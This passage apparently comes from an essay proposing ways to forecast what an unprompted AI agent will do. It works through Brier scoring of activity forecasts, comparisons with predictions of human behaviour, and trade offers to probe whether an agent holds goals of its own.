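When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for an unusual metaphor, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Telling an agent to be original may therefore make its first choice somewhat less predictable without widening the range it chooses from.

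These are single short answers to a request, but small differences can grow when an agent acts for days. The 13 agents on the island ran on the same model and started from the same files, but one ended up bowling and another drawing sailboats.

### Scoring forecasts of an idle agent

Chen and colleagues' method of scoring forecasts would also work for an agent with no task. Before the run, the developer who trained the model and the person who built the agent would each assign probabilities to a fixed list of activities. Afterwards, several readers who had not seen the forecasts would choose the listed activity that best described the run. Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict every decision a superintelligence makes would not rule this out, because the forecasts cover only kinds of activity.

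With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score for one run is the sum of (*p* − *y*)² over all the kinds on the list, where *p* is the probability the forecaster assigned to a kind and *y* is 1 for the kind that occurred and 0 for the rest. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

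Suppose a developer has read transcripts from an earlier version of a model and expects the new one to write about its own nature. She gives that outcome 70%, and gives 15%, 10% and 5% to three other entries, one of which covers anything she hasn't thought of. If she is right, her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.125. Someone with no idea, who gives each entry 25%, scores 0.75 whatever happens.

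| What the agent does | Developer's probability | Her score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Writes about its own nature | 70% | 0.125 |
| Experiments on its own thinking | 15% | 1.225 |
| Works on a project | 10% | 1.325 |
| Something else | 5% | 1.425 |

We could learn little from one run. Suppose that ten copies of the agent run separately, and that seven write about their own nature, two experiment on themselves and one works on a project. The developer's average score is (7 × 0.125 + 2 × 1.225 + 1.325)/10 = 0.465. A forecast that matched these proportions would have scored 0.46, the best possible score for a single forecast applied to all ten runs, so hers was nearly as good as it could be. But her lead over the person with no idea is only about 1.7 standard errors, which could fairly easily be luck. With 30 runs in the same proportions, the lead would be about 3 standard errors.

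This test would use forecasts and a list of kinds of behavior, both made before the runs, unlike the entropy calculation for Szeider's 18 runs. But any such list would miss some surprises, because a surprising action can belong to a kind already on it. For example, "throwing things" would have covered the mid-air throw that Cloos and colleagues' agents discovered, although the researchers had no idea that it worked.

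To find out whether the activity is humanlike, the organisers could ask another group what a *person* would do in the agent's position, with the same tools and instructions, and score their answers against what the agent did. If this group did as well as the developer, knowing about people would be enough to anticipate the agent. If the developer did much better, the agent would be predictable but not very humanlike.

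Forecasting an agent's goals requires a different question from forecasting its activities, because a list of activities doesn't show why the agent chose them. Partway through a run, the organisers could offer the agent a trade, such as more memory in exchange for deleting half its notes on ant colonies. An agent that cares about the ants should refuse more often than one that writes about them only because it was prompted to explore. Forecasters would estimate beforehand how likely the agent is to accept.

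The organisers could then show everyone the first 30 runs and ask for new forecasts of the next 30. If scores improved, that would be evidence that people can learn to predict the agent. If they didn't, the agent's choices might be close to random or might follow a pattern that people couldn't see. To distinguish these, the organisers could train a forecasting program on several thousand further runs. If the program did no better than the people, the choices would more likely be close to random. If it predicted the agent's trades well, and people still couldn't after studying the same runs and hearing the best available explanations, there would be a serious possibility that the agent had a goal humans can't conceive of.
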